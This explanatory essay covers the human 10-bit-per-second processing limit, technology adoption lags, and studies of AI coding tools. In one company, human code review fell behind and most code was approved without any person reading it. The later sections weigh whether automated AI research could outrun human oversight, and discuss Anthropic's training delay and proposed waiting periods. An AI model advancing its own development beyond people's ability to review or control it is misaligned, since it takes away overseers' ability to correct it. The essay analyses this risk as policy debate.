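| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.7 seconds | 18 |
| Reading English | – | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | half a second each | 30 to 50 |

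James G. Miller's students managed about 6 bits a second around 1960, close to the current estimate of ten. The senses take in far more. Each of the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in an eye can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister regard the gap between that total and ten bits a second as one of the largest unexplained numbers in brain science.

Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about a billion waking seconds in 50 years. At 10 bits a second, that allows for about 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.3 gigabytes. A typical American home connection, which The New York Times (2024) puts at 262 million bits a second, could download this in 40 seconds. As English text, it would fill about 20,000 books of 100,000 words each.

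A doctor who needs an hour a day to read every new finding in her speciality would need 16 hours a day after four years if the number of findings doubled every year and her reading speed stayed the same. Summaries a tenth as long would delay this by only a little over three years.

Zheng and Meister answer several objections to their figure. If some people had photographic memories, they would easily win memory contests, yet the champions' rates are the modest ones in the table. The impression of seeing a whole scene in sharp detail is an illusion, because people see clearly only near the centre of their gaze. To test whether people might learn a great deal unconsciously, Zheng and Meister consider kittens raised among vertical stripes, which partly rewired their brains. Even a kitten that perfectly learned that lines vary over 40 degrees instead of 180 would have gained only log₂(180/40),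 or about 2 bits. This lesson is very simple, so the example can't show that all unconscious learning yields so little information.

Deciding what to count is a more serious difficulty. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure includes only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a key slightly harder, sitting upright or noticing a smell of smoke adds nothing to the typist's score. Zheng and Meister accept that they can't measure activities that have no correct result, such as dancing. Their figures for language also depend on how well they assume people can predict the next word or syllable, which is partly why they give 13 bits a second for listening and 39 for speech.

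The estimate also casts doubt on the idea that people could keep up by merging with their machines, as Kurzweil expected them to. Elon Musk has promoted brain implants as a way around the slowness of fingers, but Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, no faster than by telephone. Their prediction covers only communication, so a device that did some of the thinking itself could still help, as a calculator does.

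Even 10 bits a second is fast enough to learn most new tools. A 500-page manual holds about a million characters, or roughly a million bits of information, which someone could absorb at that rate in 28 hours. Practice takes longer, but not decades. If countries take decades to adopt a technology, the speed of human thought can't be the main cause.

### From invention to everyday use

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

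Records rarely show when a technology first reached a country, so the two economists inferred the date from later figures, such as steel output or the number of telephones. In their model, use rises steeply when a technology has just arrived and then flattens. If a country's curve is still steep when other countries' curves have flattened, the technology probably arrived there later. In Comin and Hobijn (2008), a working version of the paper, this method gave precise and plausible dates for two-thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data.

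The 45-year average is a poor forecast for any particular invention because the time technologies took to arrive varied widely. In the working version, where the average was 47 years, the standard deviation was 39 years, and differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation. Arrival time also depends on trade, wealth and government, as well as on people's ability to adapt.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The average adoption lag was 41 years, but it fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Some of this fall may be an artefact, because a technology invented in 2005 can't yet have a lag of 30 years, so countries that will adopt it late are missing from the average. However, Comin and Hobijn found that adoption had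 been speeding up throughout the two centuries they studied, long before digital technology. If innovations also arrive at ever shorter intervals, as Geoffrey West's model of cities implies, people need some of that extra speed just to keep up.

ChatGPT spread much faster than any of these averages. It had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users company-wide in September 2026. The number doubled three times in about two years, then grew by only about half in the next year. It can't exceed the world's population, whereas most curves in this debate have no known upper bound.

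By Comin and Hobijn's measure, ChatGPT's lag was close to zero in many countries. People could open it in a browser, using phones and networks that had taken decades to spread. But the user figures include anyone who uses it at least once a week. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in 2024 that about 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI, but estimated that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

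Reorganising work around a tool takes much longer than starting to use it. The economic historian Paul David described in 1990 how American factories adopted electricity. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1900 and only a little over half by 1920, about four decades after the first power stations opened.

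Fink and colleagues measure part of this difference by separating when a technology arrives from how intensively people use it. Developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, although that gap has begun to narrow for technologies introduced after 2000. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once intensity of use is included. The share of farmers who own a tractor cannot exceed 100%, but the work they do with tractors can keep growing.

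### A software company told to double its output

Programmers were among the first to reorganise their work around AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output within twelve months, measured by the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check.

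Little changed when the order went out, but the company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. After nine months, the heaviest users were producing about three times as much, while light users had gained nothing. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12%, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

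Each programmer's output doubled and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

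For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. Multiplying these shares by the totals shows that the number no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, which is only slightly more per reviewer. He and colleagues measured this directly and found that the typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month. People did about as much careful reviewing as before, approved more code without comment, and left the rest to machines.

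The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. But reversals don't capture problems that take years to appear, such as code that nobody at the company understands well enough to change.

The study does not establish exactly how much of the gain came from AI, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.5 to 2.09, depending on how much of a company-wide rise in early 2026 was due to AI. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Even so, its output took ten months to double. METR's time horizon for leading AI systems would have grown about fivefold in that time at its recent rate of one doubling every 129 days. The two measures have no common unit, but the company's output clearly did not rise in step with AI's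 capabilities.

### Seventeen times the code, a third more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether extra code became finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because by 2026 few people avoided AI altogether.

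One study compared three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, raised the number of commits (recorded bundles of changes) by about 40%. Adding AI agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at each later stage.

| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level, with all three kinds of tool |
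|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains at the later stages, such as checking changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows. An elasticity of 0 would mean that more code was useless without more human effort, while a very high one would mean that either could easily replace the other. For a single stage, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

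Y = (aX⁻³ + (1 − a)H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is the stage's output, X is what arrives from the stage before, H is human effort and a is the weight given to X. All of them except a start at 1. The next table keeps human effort at 1 and shows what happens when AI increases X.

| Increase in X | Output if the weight a is 50% | Output if the weight a is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.21 | 1.68 |
| Tenfold | 1.26 | 2.15 |
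| Unlimited | 1.26 | 2.15 |

Even unlimited code would therefore raise output only modestly, and nearly all the gain would come from the first few doublings of code. The slow steps behind Max More's forecast of a surge would limit output less. They correspond to an elasticity of 0.5, which allows a tenfold gain when the weight is 90%.

The human limit may also apply to customers. On four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people need more time to discover them. They also had little data on software that companies build for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

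The ceiling in the table assumes that human effort stays fixed and that people keep doing the later stages. If AI also takes over the checking, as it largely did at the company He and colleagues studied, the ceiling rises or disappears. The elasticity describes the tools of 2022 to 2026, so it provides little evidence about a process that no longer involves people.

### Whether people slow the technology or it goes around them

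In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the speed at which people and institutions adapt to keep limiting how fast AI changes society. Their restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long chain of causes between an improvement in AI and its effect on society. An AI system does good or harm only when someone deploys it, and before that, firms have to build products, customers have to trust them, and organisations have to change their routines. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves. They conclude that society would have many chances to shape the results, and that people should worry less about how fast capabilities grow.

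In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century's progress in about a decade. This requires only that AI can stand in for human researchers, not that it can improve itself, and they think it could happen even if developers stop adding computing power and improve their software more slowly. They expect this to bring "grand challenges" in quick succession, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI that helps autocrats hold power, and races to claim resources in space. Some decisions about these challenges would be hard to reverse, so a society that reacted too slowly might not be able to correct its mistakes later.

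If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a legislature that met every two years would face 20 years' worth of change between sessions. If a new technology still took 15 years to spread, inventors would produce 150 years' worth of advances in the meantime.

| | If people act as a brake | If technology goes around them |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities | May improve quickly | Improve quickly and speed up other research |
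| Effects on society | Spread over decades | May be slow at first, then very fast |
| Best time to act | When people deploy AI | Before research speeds up |

Slow adoption is weaker evidence than it seems that people will slow technological progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions are slow, and that is why they are worried. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The adoption lags and the app marketplaces fit either view, because the dispute is about whether progress in the technology itself has to wait for people.

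The evidence is mixed on how far AI can bypass people who can't keep up with it. In a small case, reviewers at a software company fell behind on AI-written code, and within months the company was letting more of it through without their review. In a larger case, in mathematics, OpenAI's AI systems could move on from each of their 377 October results without waiting for anyone to understand it. But programmers with all three kinds of AI tool released only 30% more software, even though their work needs no laboratory and little official approval. Medicine and construction have many more steps that depend on people or on physical processes. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, however quickly AI designs the drug.

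The evidence suggests that slow human adaptation holds technology back where people have to use, approve or trust the result, and much less where a computer can check it. AI research is closer to the second case. A laboratory can put a better training method into its next model without persuading outside customers to change, and it can test many methods automatically. If AI does advance without waiting for people to adapt, it will probably do so first inside the companies that build it. Outsiders might see little change at that stage, so slow adoption elsewhere would not rule this out.

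In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

### Slowing AI on purpose

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a similar case. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

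*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported Amodei's announcement on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and its security against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

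The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the six-week delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay applies to one large training run, while the rest of Anthropic's research continues. When the run starts, it can use what the researchers have learned in the meantime, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

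Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of such waits if they applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

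| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3½ months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | – |

(Lifland gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days, and the table assigns its two ends to the shorter and longer wait.) The waits add up because each delayed model starts helping with the next one later. But Gould and Bostock explain that the waits add up slowly, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

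All these figures come from one model of how AI would speed up its own development, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They are also medians of very wide distributions. But the main result doesn't depend on the details. Pausing one step gains little time if the work that feeds into it continues, just as faster coding saves little time if reviewing stays slow.

Critics wanted much more. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the lowered speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Lifland was more welcoming and thought the wait was useful practice, but wanted longer waits and limits on the computing power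 that companies may use for AI research.

Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Gould and Bostock's two results extend in a straight line, gaining one year would take a waiting period of about six months after every new model. That is longer than the few months that usually separate leading American companies, so a company that waited alone would probably fall behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.
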